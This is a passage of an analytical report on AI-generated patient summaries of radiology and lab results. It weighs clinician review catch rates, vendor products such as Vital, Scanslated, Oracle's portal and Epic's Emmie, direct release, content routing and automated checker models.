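AI-written visit notes give another indirect comparison. Physicians left 14.9 percent of 960 notes unedited, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one physician to 69.3 percent for another. Specialty explains part of that range, but catch rates probably vary between reviewers too, as they did among the three clinicians at Stanford. If so, a patient's protection depends on which clinician reviews her summary.

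### How many errors remain

The number of errors that get past review follows from a short formula:

errors reaching patients = number of summaries × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

At an error rate of 0.9 percent, 900 of 100,000 summaries contain a clinically significant error before review. The table shows how many remain at different catch rates, and how many would remain if a better model halved the error rate.

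| Catch rate | Errors remaining at a 0.9% error rate | Errors remaining at a 0.45% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 450 |
| One third | 600 | 300 |
| Two thirds | 300 | 150 |
| 90% | 90 | 45 |

If reviewers catch one third of the errors, as the physicians did with the portal replies, they stop 300 and let 600 through. If they take a minute to review each summary, they spend more than five hours for each error they catch. At a catch rate of 90 percent, they would spend about two hours per error.

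The formula leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. A tired doctor might change the woman's follow-up from "6 to 12 months" to "6 to 12 weeks". If that happened in one summary in 1,000, reviewers would add 100 errors, offsetting a third of the 300 they catch.

### When the model improves

A better model can make reviewers less careful because they see fewer errors. Suppose a model makes 900 errors and reviewers catch two thirds of them, leaving 300. The hospital then installs a model with half the error rate, but reviewers catch only one third of its 450 errors. That still leaves 300, so patients are no safer.

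Halving the AI's error rate could leave patients worse off if the share of errors that reviewers miss more than doubles. For example, if errors fell from 900 to 450 but the catch rate fell from 90 percent to two thirds, the number of missed errors would rise from 90 to 150.

This can't happen if reviewers were missing more than half of the errors. If they caught one third of the old model's 900 errors, 600 would remain, whereas the new model would leave only 450 even if nobody reviewed its summaries. A hospital with weak review therefore gains more from halving the error rate than from keeping its reviewers. Complacency could do more harm at a hospital with excellent review.

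Each check also stops fewer errors on average. In the first example, reviewers read 100,000 summaries in both cases, but they stopped 600 errors with the old model and 150 with the new one.

### Making errors easier to notice

The simplest aid is to show the source report and the summary side by side, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember one while reading the other. The clinicians in Bedi and colleagues' study still missed about half the omissions with the source text available. They had it in every review, so the study can't show how much this helps.

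Software can also highlight words for severity and certainty, which models often drop or change. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an AI summary that changed a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, to "severe". If both words were highlighted, a reviewer could quickly spot the mismatch. The argument for highlighting is based on errors like this one, not on a measured improvement in how many errors reviewers catch.

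Linking each summary sentence to its source in the report would help reviewers catch unsupported additions. A reviewer who clicks on "mild emphysema" sees the matching line in the report, while "Most spots this small are harmless" has no link because nothing in the report supports it. These links don't reveal omissions, so the software also has to mark report sentences that have no counterpart in the summary.

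Bedi and colleagues tested software that flags possible errors and omissions in summaries. It used a language model to score whether each summary sentence had support in the source, and whether each source sentence was important and missing from the summary. It then marked doubtful summary sentences in red and probable omissions in blue.

When software flagged possible omissions, clinicians highlighted 60.3 percent of the true omissions, compared with 50.4 percent without flags, a difference that could be due to chance. Also counting every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician marked it, raises the figure to 79.0 percent. That overstates the share clinicians caught, because they marked only about half of the flagged sentences. Fewer than one flag in five pointed to a true omission, so clinicians had some reason to ignore the flags. Editing reduced omissions by about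 12 percentage points both with and without flags, which suggests that the flags did not make the final summaries more complete.

Flags may also draw attention away from what they don't mark. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers who examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without prompts to 39 percent with them. A reviewer who sees no flag on the woman's summary may likewise assume it includes the follow-up scan.

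*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports with tools designed for checking. Review time didn't change, because the physicians still had to verify everything. They found no safety-critical problems, so the pilot couldn't test whether the tools help reviewers catch them.

A hospital could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting test errors. The software would occasionally change "right lung" to "left lung" in a summary, or delete the mention of a follow-up scan, and record whether the reviewer noticed. If the reviewer approved the faulty version, the software would block it, reveal the error and restore the original text. If reviewers caught 33 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between about 24 and 43 percent.

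Researchers already plant errors to measure how well reviewers perform. Doing this routinely might also keep reviewers alert, since planting serious errors in 1 percent of summaries would roughly double the number they encounter. A hospital would have to measure whether it does, and would need a reliable way to stop the planted errors from reaching patients.

Training alone may not keep errors from misleading physicians. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

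### What review adds besides corrections

Supporters of sign-off can reply that counting caught errors undervalues it, because a clinician can also improve a summary that contains no errors. Dartmouth gives an example from portal messages. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require her to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

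The ordering clinician can add details to the explanation of a result, such as telling a woman with a nodule that his office has booked her next scan. He also knows what she has read when she calls. These benefits don't depend on catching a high share of errors, but they do require him to think about the patient instead of approving the draft after a glance.

A named contact is useful to a worried patient, and Naidu and colleagues found that patients generally accept AI-assisted communication when clinician oversight is explicit. A hospital can also list a contact under an unreviewed summary, but the person who answers may never have seen the text the patient is asking about.

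## Sending summaries straight to patients

Several companies already sell software that explains results to patients without a clinician reading the explanation first. Vital rewrites whole reports. Scanslated keeps the radiologist's text and adds definitions, while Oracle and Epic have built assistants that answer patients' questions about their results. These products can go wrong in different ways, so a hospital can't judge one by a study of another.

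### Vital in the emergency department

Vital's software gives emergency patients a personal web page that keeps them informed while they wait. A clerk asks for a mobile number at registration, and the software texts the patient a link to the page, which needs no app or password. More than 60 percent of emergency patients use the page during their visit, according to Vital's *Emergency department software*. Healthcare IT News' *Children’s Hospital LA launches AI-driven ER patient app* reports that Children's Hospital Los Angeles offers the software to families.

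The software reads the hospital's record system in real time. Once a radiology report is in the record, a language model can rewrite it for the patient's page. Vital's *Generative AI to improve patient understanding* describes a custom-trained model whose instructions vary with the type of document. The only work Vital describes for hospital staff is asking for a phone number at registration, so no clinician approves the text.

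For common laboratory tests, Vital provides descriptions and videos that it prepared in advance, including 2,000 pages in English and Spanish. This avoids the risk of an invented explanation for a patient's slightly high potassium level, but the prepared text also can't take account of the patient's kidney disease.

Hospitals can also delay some results. In Vital's example, normal results appear immediately and abnormal ones after 30 to 60 minutes, while critical ones, such as cancer or the loss of a pregnancy, may never appear on the page. Half an hour may give the emergency physician time to reach the patient first, but the delay doesn't guarantee that anyone will. A result missing from Vital's page will usually still be in the hospital's portal because of the information-blocking rules.

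### Vital's study of 1,982 summaries

Vital launched its rewriting tool in August 2023 and put a free public version on its website. At the launch, Vital said that a panel of physicians from inside and outside the company had checked nearly 2,000 of the tool's texts and found 0.6 percent unsafe, meaning that wrong or missing information could have harmed the patient.

In a peer-reviewed paper published a year later, *Patient-Readable Radiology Report Summaries Generated via Large Language Model* (Sterling, Brann and colleagues, 2024), eight board-certified physicians rated 1,982 summaries of CT, MRI, ultrasound and X-ray reports. They judged 1,967 of them safe and rated 92 percent of the summaries good or very good, according to Vital (2024).

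The other 15 summaries make up 0.8 percent, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 1.3 percent. That rate is close to the pooled estimate of 0.9 percent for clinically significant errors. At 0.8 percent, a hospital releasing 1,000 summaries a week would send out seven or eight unsafe ones.

This test was large for its time and covered the main kinds of scan. However, Sterling is Vital's director of clinical innovation and research, and one of his co-authors, Justin Schrager, founded the company with Aaron Patzer. The Munich trial also found severe faults in 4 to 8 percent of reports, several times the rate in this test. The Munich patients all had cancer, which probably explains part of the difference, and the two groups of physicians may have used different thresholds for a severe fault.

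Vital's website still advertises the tool as 99.4 percent "accurate & safe", which matches the 2023 announcement rather than the slightly lower figure in the paper. According to the website, the tool has produced more than 100,000 texts. If 0.6 percent of those were unsafe, about 600 patients received one.

Patients gave the texts a thumbs-up 99.9 percent of the time. If the patients who voted were typical, most of those who received an unsafe text must have approved of it, because they didn't know it was wrong. For example, a patient who reads that she has a spot on her left lung doesn't know that the radiologist wrote "right".

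In 2023 Vital also called its error rate "substantially safer" than ordinary communication between doctors and patients, citing a study that found miscommunication in nearly half of malpractice claims. That comparison doesn't work because malpractice claims are cases in which a patient already believes something went wrong, whereas Vital's 0.6 percent is a share of all the texts its physicians checked.

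### Scanslated's definitions

Scanslated leaves the radiologist's report unchanged. Its software underlines medical terms in the text, and the patient taps a term to see an explanation and often a diagram. Royal Health, which includes Scanslated in its own portal, describes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* a library of explanations, all written by radiologists, for more than 11,000 terms and phrases in English and Spanish.

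The software builds the page in one or two seconds when the patient opens a finished report. It uses the report and a few details such as the patient's age and sex. Radiologists don't change how they work. Carle Health's *New software improves communication for Radiology* (March 2023) announced the same kind of page for its patients.

The library explains terms as radiologists use them, unlike a dictionary. Nicholas Befera, Scanslated's chief executive, gives "unremarkable" as an example in ACR's *Patient Friendly Radiology Reports*. A patient may find the word dismissive or even worrying, but to a radiologist it means that nothing looked abnormal.

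A radiologist can check the software's explanation of "nodule" once, and every patient whose report contains the term then sees the same words. A language model writes a new summary for each patient, and any sentence in it could be wrong. The woman with the lung nodule would still see "indeterminate" and the recommendation for another scan, because the software can't delete or soften either.

Definitions also have limits. She can't tell from them which finding matters most. "No pleural effusion" might lead her to a description of fluid around the lungs, which she doesn't have. And if the radiologist who wrote the standard explanation of a nodule correctly noted that most nodules are harmless, she would read this despite her kidney cancer, just as she did in the AI summary.

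### How families used the definitions

Stanford and Duke made Scanslated's interactive reports available for 391,713 imaging exams at their children's hospitals between January 2024 and November 2025. Families viewed the standard report for 50.5 percent of the exams but the interactive report for only 9 percent, according to AuntMinnie. Those who opened the interactive report spent an average of 3.29 minutes on it.

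Of the families who answered a survey, 92.6 percent said the explanations and diagrams improved their understanding, and 91 percent felt better prepared for follow-up visits. Scanslated reports that, among Duke's patients in general, 97 percent of 1,774 respondents said the definitions and diagrams helped.

The ratings are good, but they come from people who chose to open the page and answer. More than four in five families who read the standard report never looked at the explained version. Some may have already understood the report, and others may not have noticed the link. Direct release makes an explanation available for every result, but a hospital also has to put it where patients will see it.

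### The Vermont pilot

In *The Impact of Large Language Model-Generated Radiology Report Summaries on Patient Comprehension*, Berigan, Short and colleagues (2024) compared defining the terms in a report with rewriting it. They randomly assigned 99 patients at the University of Vermont Medical Center to four groups. One group received only the standard report. The other three also received a Scanslated report (with definitions), a summary by Google's Gemini, or both.

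Patients given Scanslated had about three times the odds of reporting better understanding as patients given only the standard report, and patients given both had about five times the odds, according to AuntMinnie's *Large language models help patients understand radiology reports*. The groups didn't differ clearly in how often patients felt the need to search online. Each group had only about 25 patients, so the true odds could be very different. Befera, Scanslated's chief executive, is a co-author, so he helped evaluate his own product.

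The Gemini groups did not test direct release, because the researchers edited 41 of the 51 Gemini summaries before patients saw them, usually to remove suggestions about prognosis, treatment or cause. The trial is almost certainly the one with the long wait that Naidu and colleagues describe. If the hospital had sent Gemini's text straight to patients, about four in five would have read something the researchers wanted to change. Many of the removed statements may have been harmless or even true, but we can't know from the trial how patients would have reacted to them.

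### Oracle's portal

Oracle, which competes with Epic in hospital record systems, released an AI patient portal across the United States on August 12, 2026. According to Oracle (2026), patients can ask about diagnoses, test results and treatment options and get answers that draw on their medical record. A visual bar marks AI-written text, and the answers cite their sources. The citations could help a careful patient find the line in the report that a sentence is based on. When Oracle announced the plan in 2025, Healthcare Dive reported that the company was using OpenAI's models.

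Oracle has tried to limit errors by restricting what the assistant may say. The company says the portal's safeguards prevent the assistant from giving diagnoses, medical advice or treatment recommendations. According to its release notes, *May 2026 (26.04.01)* (2026), answers should also be neutral, factual and non-interpretive.

That rule is hard to follow when a patient wants to know what a result means. One of Oracle's own sample questions is "How am I managing my diabetes?", which an assistant can't answer usefully without some interpretation. If the woman asked whether her lung nodule was cancer, a strictly factual assistant could only repeat that the radiologist couldn't tell and had recommended another scan. This would avoid falsely reassuring her, but she might well ask a less cautious chatbot instead.

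### Emmie and Ask Emmie

Sutter Health in California was the first to offer Ask Emmie, Epic's chat assistant in MyChart, as Pennic (2026) reported in *HIMSS26* that March. Reid Health, which serves Indiana and Ohio, followed in May. Community Health Network went live in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation*. In *Community Health Network Adopts Emmie, an AI Assistant in MyChart* (2026), Epic promises the network's patients immediate answers based on their charts.

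Reid Health says it tried the assistant on its employees before offering it to patients. Patients have to turn on "Preview Features" in their account settings to use some functions. The assistant can explain X-ray, CT and MRI results and use details from clinicians' notes, according to Reid Health's *MyReid Patient Portal*. Sutter Health's *Emmie* describes an assistant that is available to all patients and can find or summarize anything they can see in their charts.

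Access to the chart should help with cases like the woman's, but only if the assistant reads the part that contains the relevant fact. At Sutter, the assistant can't retrieve records from other health systems, so it would miss a kidney operation at another hospital unless a Sutter document mentioned it. Reid's chief information officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, told Epic that the assistant there has the last 12 months of test results. The woman's operation was four years ago, so the assistant would have to find it in a note or list of past conditions.

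Epic promoted this kind of chat at its August 2025 meeting by citing a clinical trial at UC San Diego Health. Becker's Hospital Review's *‘This isn’t just hype’* later reported preliminary results from the trial. Three in four of the more than 120 respondents said they were very or extremely likely to use the chatbot again if MyChart offered it. People with less education gave it significantly higher scores.

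Christopher Longhurst, the health system's chief clinical and innovation officer, thought this might help bridge the digital divide. He had also been a research participant and found the tool helpful. High scores from people with less education would matter a great deal if the answers were right, because these patients probably struggle most with the original report. But people's willingness to use a chatbot again doesn't measure how many of its answers were wrong, and the San Diego figures include no error rate.

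### Which results the products leave out

The table compares what the companies and hospitals exclude and what they tell patients. It draws on the product pages already described, Oracle's *View Test Results in Patient Portal* and Sutter Health's *Care and Clinical Questions*.

| Product | Results left out | Warning to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Vital | Critical results, if the hospital chooses; abnormal ones may come later | None on the product page |
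| Scanslated at Royal Health | None; covers every radiology result in the portal | None as standard, but a customer can add a message |
| Oracle's portal | Any that the provider delays or withholds | A notice before each chat that AI writes the answers, with advice to contact the care team or call 911 in an emergency |
| Ask Emmie at Sutter | Unfinished results, those the law bars from electronic posting, and outside records | AI can make mistakes; talk to your provider before making decisions that could affect your health |

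Only Vital describes a filter based on how bad the news is. Sutter's assistant has the same limits as the patient portal, so once a patient can open a cancer report, she can presumably ask the assistant about it too. If the report becomes final at nine on a Friday evening, the assistant could explain it a minute later, two days before her doctor's office opens.

### Correcting an answer that the doctor can't see

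In April 2026, care teams had no access to patients' conversations with Ask Emmie, Epic's Trevor Berceau told TechTarget. Sutter doesn't include the chat logs in the legal medical record and tells patients that their provider won't see them.

A wrong answer is hard to correct when the doctor doesn't know that the conversation took place. Suppose the assistant misreads the woman's report and tells her that a 6 mm spot needs no further scans. Her doctor can't notice the mistake. If she doesn't book the scan, he can't tell whether she forgot, decided against it or relied on the assistant. He has to ask her, and she may not remember the assistant's exact words.

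The patient can give the answer a thumbs-down, and Sutter uses such feedback to improve the service, but she would have to suspect the mistake first. A later improvement would not help her unless someone contacted her, and Sutter tells patients to take health concerns to their care team themselves.

A static summary in the portal is easier to correct than a chat answer. The doctor can open it during a call with the patient, find the error and send a correction, and the hospital can search for other summaries with the same error. To do this with chat answers, staff would need access to the logs and a way to recognize the same error in many different conversations.

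Epic doesn't show the conversations to clinicians because, Berceau said, doing so could undermine trust in some situations. Some patients would stop asking about embarrassing symptoms if their doctor could read their questions. In a survey cited by TechTarget, a quarter of patients preferred to ask a chatbot about such symptoms.

When Epic introduced its assistants in 2025, it said it planned for Art, its drafting tool for clinicians, to gather information from Emmie before a visit, according to The Health Care Blog. The version released the following spring didn't give doctors the transcripts of patients' conversations with Emmie. A simple compromise would be a button that lets the patient send one of Emmie's answers to her doctor, who could check the exact text while the rest of the conversation stayed private.

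Epic also runs thousands of automated tests on Emmie's output every day, Berceau said in the Miami Herald's *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided*. Epic can use them to detect when a new version of the model starts to misread a certain kind of report, and could then fix the problem for everyone, but the woman's doctor can't use them to find out what she read last night.

### What hospitals have published

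No hospital using these products appears to have published how many explanations were wrong or how many patients were harmed by them. Most of the hospitals' figures for Emmie concern administration. Community Health Network reported 73 percent fewer billing-related messages, and Rush University Medical Center reported a 58 percent reduction. Fewer billing messages mean less work for staff, but these figures don't measure whether Emmie can explain a CT scan.

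Ochsner Health reported saving more than 1,000 hours of call center time over ten months. Fierce Healthcare attributes this to Ask Emmie, but Sutter was the first to launch that feature, in March 2026, less than ten months ago. At least some of the saving must come from Emmie's older functions, such as help with scheduling.

Stanford and Duke have published figures on use of Scanslated and satisfaction with it, and Royal Health reports that none of its clients has seen more calls from patients. Vermont's editing figures show how much a hospital wanted to change, but patients there received the corrected text. The drop in follow-up messages at Memorial Hermann also applies only to drafts that clinicians reviewed.

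The lack of incident reports is weak evidence of safety. Under direct release, a hospital learns of an error mainly when a patient complains or a clinician happens to read the summary, and clinicians can't read patients' chats with an assistant. A hospital could have clinicians check a random sample of released texts each month and publish the error rate. It could do this today for fixed summaries, but for chats it would need patients' permission or some way to remove their names.

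### The case for direct release

Direct release gives patients an explanation when they are most likely to want one. This matters most in an emergency department, where patients would have left long before a reviewed summary arrived if it took three days. A patient who reads the summary while still in her treatment bay can ask a nurse about anything that worries her.

An immediate explanation may also calm people. In an experiment with 1,815 online volunteers, AI summaries of radiology reports improved comprehension and reduced anxiety, according to RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports*. The volunteers also became more willing to wait for a scheduled appointment instead of calling the doctor the same day. But they were only imagining themselves as patients, and people may be less willing to wait when the report describes their own brain.

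Direct release also gives explanations to patients whose doctors would never have sent a comment. *As more patients access health records online, many come away confused, scared* (Jones and Shea, 2026) reports experts' concerns that patients who see their records without a physician's explanation often misinterpret the results.

Supporters' best argument is probably that patients will ask AI anyway. Around a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask it a health question each week, according to OpenAI figures in TechTarget's article. The Milwaukee patient in *An AI Assistant Can Interpret Those Lab Results for You* (Ruder, 2025) gave her blood results to Claude after her doctor had told her that her tests were fine overall. His message hadn't addressed the two values that bothered her. A hospital that requires clinician review controls only the explanations it provides, so it can't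 keep patients from getting unreviewed ones elsewhere.

Siddiqui argues that free chatbots can sound certain when they are incomplete or wrong, and that the hospital should offer a safer tool connected to the patient's care. This is persuasive for an assistant with access to the chart, but less so for a fixed summary. The model that writes the summary reads only the report, and a patient could paste the same report into a chatbot and add that she once had kidney cancer. Berceau said that access to the chart makes "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety, but gave no figures. A hospital could test this by asking assistants with and without chart access the same questions about the same results.

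Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, called hospital chatbots a "net positive" in the Miami Herald article because patients need help after urgent care closes and before the clinic opens the next day. He added that the tools make errors and that hospitals need to work out how to monitor them.

### The case against direct release

Patients can't spot most errors. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, a specialist panel checked 250 MRI summaries written by GPT-4o and found hallucinations in 11 percent, along with unverified recommendations. In a later phase, patients trusted the AI summaries as much as the original reports. Their ratings don't specifically cover the faulty summaries, because they saw only two cases, but the ratings suggest that patients are no more cautious with AI text than with the original reports.

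How much serious errors count against direct release depends on how many of them clinician reviewers would catch. If reviewers catch only a third, the hospital in the earlier example makes 1,000 patients wait so that 3 can avoid a serious error. If they catch 90 percent, about 8 patients avoid one, and the wait is much easier to justify.

Bad news is a separate problem because even an accurate summary can do harm. Suppose the woman's scan had shown that her kidney cancer had spread. The radiologist might write "multiple pulmonary nodules, consistent with metastatic disease", and a good summary would state that cancer had spread to her lungs. She could read this alone on Friday night, with nobody to tell her about treatment.

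The hospital usually can't hold back the source report, and she would probably look up "metastatic" within minutes. The summary still removes any doubt about what the word means. Some patients would prefer the summary to an evening of searching, and others would rather hear the news from their doctor. *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports* cites work on cancer care that found the same tension in releasing the results themselves directly, which shortened waits but increased anxiety over ambiguous findings.

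Vital lets hospitals omit critical results, so it evidently accepts that some news should come from a person. Other software could connect the patient to a doctor. K Health's chief executive said in the Miami Herald article that Patient GPT, the company's chatbot for Hartford HealthCare, can book an appointment with a doctor in as little as 15 minutes if demand allows. A doctor the patient has never met can't discuss her treatment plan in detail but can tell her what usually happens next.

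Finally, direct release doesn't prompt anyone to act. A clinician who signs off on a summary has to open the result, and may notice that the patient needs a call. When the summary goes out automatically, the ordering clinician still has the source report in his inbox, but he may assume the patient has already had her explanation. If the summary wrongly reassures her, she also has less reason to call him. The greater willingness to wait seen in the volunteer experiment helps when the summary is right, but could delay care when it omits something urgent.

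TechTarget cites early data showing that 42 percent of people who use an AI chatbot don't follow up with a doctor. Many of them presumably didn't need to, but a hospital that can't see the conversations can't identify those who did.

Suchi Saria, who studies computer science and health policy at Johns Hopkins University, said in the same Miami Herald article that errors will happen and that the question is how quickly someone detects and corrects them. The current products are weak by that standard. The release notes for Oracle's assistant mention no alert to staff even when it detects that a patient may be suicidal. They describe a message that directs the patient to help.

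Alerting staff is technically easy. Vital's software already lets emergency patients tap "I'm thirsty" or "I'm cold" to send a request to a technician or other staff member. If nobody is signed in to answer, the buttons disappear so no request goes unread. A hospital could put a similar button under each AI summary so that patients who don't understand it or think it is wrong can alert a nurse.

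## Reviewing only some summaries

A hospital that can't have clinicians read every AI summary can have them read some. It can hold summaries of worrying or uncertain reports for review and release the rest, use an automated checker to pick out summaries that don't match their source reports, or release everything and audit a random share afterward. These methods find different errors, and a hospital can combine them.

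### Routing by content

With content routing, the source report determines whether a clinician reads the summary. For the woman's chest CT, it might work like this:

1. The radiologist signs the report, and the language model drafts the summary.
2. The software looks up the type of test and any standard category the radiologist assigned.
3. A language model reads the source report and answers fixed questions. Does it mention a possible cancer? Does it mention a finding that needs urgent action? Does it use uncertain wording, such as "indeterminate" or "cannot exclude"?
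4. If any answer is yes, the summary goes to the ordering clinician for sign-off. If every answer is no, the patient gets it at once.

The software holds her summary for clinician review because the radiologist wrote "indeterminate". It has to answer these questions from the source report, because a summary that left out that word would look safe to release.

A simple word search would take less computing power than a language model but would hold too many summaries for review. For example, it would match the word "suspicious" in "no suspicious nodules."

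Breast imaging offers an easier rule, because radiologists give each exam a standard BI-RADS category from 0 to 6. In the European Society of Radiology's *ChatGPT-4o powers AI-generated simplified breast imaging reports for enhanced patient comprehension*, ChatGPT-4o simplified reports in categories 0 to 2 well but had more trouble with categories 3 to 6, especially category 3, which means "probably benign". A hospital could use the category alone to decide which summaries to release, sending out those for categories 1 and 2 and holding those for 3 and above.

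If normal results always come with an instant explanation, patients whose summaries are "awaiting review" may guess that something is wrong. The hospital could hold a few normal summaries at random to make the delay less revealing, but the patients whose summaries were held would wait for no medical reason.

### What a missed flag means

A Stanford team led by Ish Talati tested how well language models detect critical findings, such as signs of a medical emergency. Carey's *General-purpose LLMs can be used to track true critical findings* reports the results for GPT-4 and a smaller model, Mistral-7B, and the table shows those for GPT-4. Recall is the share of real findings that the model detected, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

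| Type of critical finding | Precision, mixed scans | Recall, mixed scans | Precision, chest X-rays | Recall, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or worsening | 90.1% | 86.9% | 82.6% | 98.3% |
| Known and not worsening | 80.9% | 85.0% | 76.9% | 71.4% |
| Suspected but not certain | 80.5% | 94.3% | 70.8% | 85.0% |

Suppose 100 reports each contain one new critical finding. At a recall of 87 percent, the software holds 87 of the summaries for clinician review and releases 13 that no clinician has read. Most of those 13 will be accurate. At the 4 percent rate of severe factual errors in the Munich trial, about 0.5 of them would be seriously wrong on average. The more common harm is that a patient learns of a critical finding, such as a new blood clot in her lung, from the summary before anyone has called her.

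A hospital might miss fewer than 13. If a report has two critical findings, the software only needs to detect one to hold the summary. And if the hospital holds all three types, it will still hold a summary when the model lists a new finding as a suspected one.

But the test was also easier than real work. *Out of the box LLMs flag critical radiology findings* drew the mixed scans from the 2,715 of 440,537 reports that contained at least one of 210 terms for critical findings. This left out any report that described an emergency in other words, so the true recall may be lower.

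Precision would fall too, because critical findings are much rarer in ordinary work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports have a critical finding, and the software detects 9 of them but also flags 2 percent of the other 990. It would hold about 29 summaries for review, and fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. False alarms matter less than missed findings, since each false alarm takes a clinician about a minute to review.

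Two of the 125 mixed reports set off a content filter, and the researchers excluded them. A hospital can't leave reports out, so its software should hold any summary it fails to sort. Talati said the approach needed further refinement before clinical use, according to Imaging Technology News' *Report Shows GPT-4 Can Detect, Classify Critical Findings in Radiology Reports* (2025). Newer models may well do better than GPT-4, but a hospital would have to check this on its own reports.

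A rule limited to critical findings would also fail the woman with the cough. An indeterminate 6 mm nodule needs no immediate action, so the software would release her summary, including the sentence about harmless spots. The hospital needs to ask a model separately about possible cancer and about uncertainty, and Talati's figures don't measure how well a model would answer those questions.

### From 1,000 reports to the errors released

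Suppose that 300 of 1,000 reports mention a possible cancer, a critical finding or real doubt, and the other 700 are routine. Alabed and colleagues estimated that 0.9 percent of summaries contain a clinically significant error, which would be 9 of these 1,000. Assume that 6 of the 9 come from the 300 harder reports. Assume also that the routing rule has GPT-4's recall of 87 percent and precision of 90 percent, and that reviewers catch two-thirds of the errors in the summaries they review.

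| | Reports the rule should hold | Routine reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Serious errors before review | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Summaries held for review | 261 | 29 | 290 |
| Serious errors among those held | 5.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Serious errors corrected | 3.5 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Serious errors released | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

Clinicians spend just under 5 hours reviewing 290 summaries at a minute each, instead of nearly 17 hours reviewing all 1,000. Patients receive 5.4 serious errors, compared with 3 if clinicians reviewed everything and 9 if they reviewed nothing. Clinicians catch about twice as many serious errors per hour as they would reviewing all 1,000. If they catch only one in three of the serious errors in the summaries they review, patients receive 7.2.

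A better routing rule would not help much. A perfect rule would hold all 300 harder reports for review and release the rest, but patients would still receive 5 serious errors. Three would come from correctly released routine reports, and reviewers would miss the other two.

The saving also depends on errors clustering in the harder reports. If the 9 errors were spread evenly, the 290 held summaries would contain only 2.6 of them, and 7.3 would reach patients. Holding the harder reports would then work no better than holding 290 summaries at random. The Munich results and the breast imaging study both suggest that errors cluster, but no study has measured how strongly they cluster across a whole department's reports.

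### Checking with a second model

An automated checker looks for errors in the summary itself, so it can find some of those that content routing releases. Before release, a second model could list the facts in the report and the summary and compare the two lists, much as GPT-5 did in the Stanford stress test. For the woman's nodule, the comparison might look like this:

| Fact | Source report | AI summary | Result |
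|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Solid nodule | Small spot | Match |
| Location | Right upper lobe | Upper part of the right lung | Match |
| Size | 6 mm | About 6 millimeters | Match |
| Certainty | Indeterminate | Cannot show for certain what it is | Match |
| Outlook | Nothing | Most spots this small are harmless | Not in the report |
| Next step | CT in 6 to 12 months | Another scan in 6 to 12 months | Match |

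The software would send the summary to her doctor with the fifth row marked. He would have one sentence to decide on, and he would probably think of the kidney cancer.

The checker also has to allow some additions, because one that flagged every definition would hold almost every summary. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a useful way to write such rules. For each test case, it specified which statements were permitted, mandatory or forbidden. For example, a report of a clot in the lung had to mention any strain on the right side of the heart, and naming the wrong side of the body was forbidden. For the woman's summary, the rules would permit a definition of emphysema, require mention of the follow-up scan, and forbid any prediction that the radiologist didn't make.

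Ordinary software can enforce some of these rules, for example by checking that "6" and "right" appear in both texts. Paschali and colleagues suggest using a rule on severity and region words to trigger human review. But counting shared words is a poor way to check meaning, because an accurate summary may replace "nodule" with "spot".

*MedVAL* (2025) describes a language model that checks AI-written medical texts and gives each one a risk grade with an explanation. A hospital could hold every summary above a chosen grade for clinician review. The model's grades correlated strongly with physicians' grades, while scores based on word overlap correlated weakly. That comparison used conclusions that AI had written from radiologists' findings. The paper's tasks also included simplified reports, which are closer to what a hospital would need.

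### The Stanford rubric

Another Stanford team, led by Bonnie Armstrong, published a scoring guide for patient-friendly radiology reports in September 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports*, a grader scores the text from 1 to 3 on clarity, content, certainty, tone and verbosity. A score of 1 on anything except verbosity means the hospital shouldn't send the text.

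The researchers had ChatGPT-4.1 and Claude 4.0 write reports of deliberately varied quality, so they knew roughly what grades each should receive. ChatGPT-5 then graded 480 reports. Its agreement with the intended grades was moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 80 laypeople did about as well, at 0.43. But when the release rule used ChatGPT-5's grades, 88.1 percent of the decisions matched those based on the intended grades.

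About 57 of the 480 decisions were different, and the published summary doesn't separate bad reports released from good ones held, so a hospital can't tell from the 88.1 percent figure what share of bad reports the checker would catch. The share of correct decisions also depends on how many of the reports are bad. In a hospital where 9 summaries in 1,000 have a serious error, a checker that approved everything would make the right decision 99.1 percent of the time and catch none of the errors. A checker that wrongly held 12 percent of the good summaries would give clinicians about 119 extra texts to read for every 1,000, to find at most nine bad ones.

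The rubric still covers problems that comparing facts would miss, such as a frightening tone. Armstrong's team wants further training and validation before any hospital relies on it.

### The Wisconsin and Epic judge

UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, already uses an automated checker, but for AI summaries of patients' charts, which help clinicians prepare for visits, rather than for explanations of medical results. A language model scores each summary on nine points, including accuracy, thoroughness and stigmatizing language, and flags those that fall short without correcting them. UW Health also uses the tool to monitor AI-drafted visit notes, and other health systems can adopt it for free, according to WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026).

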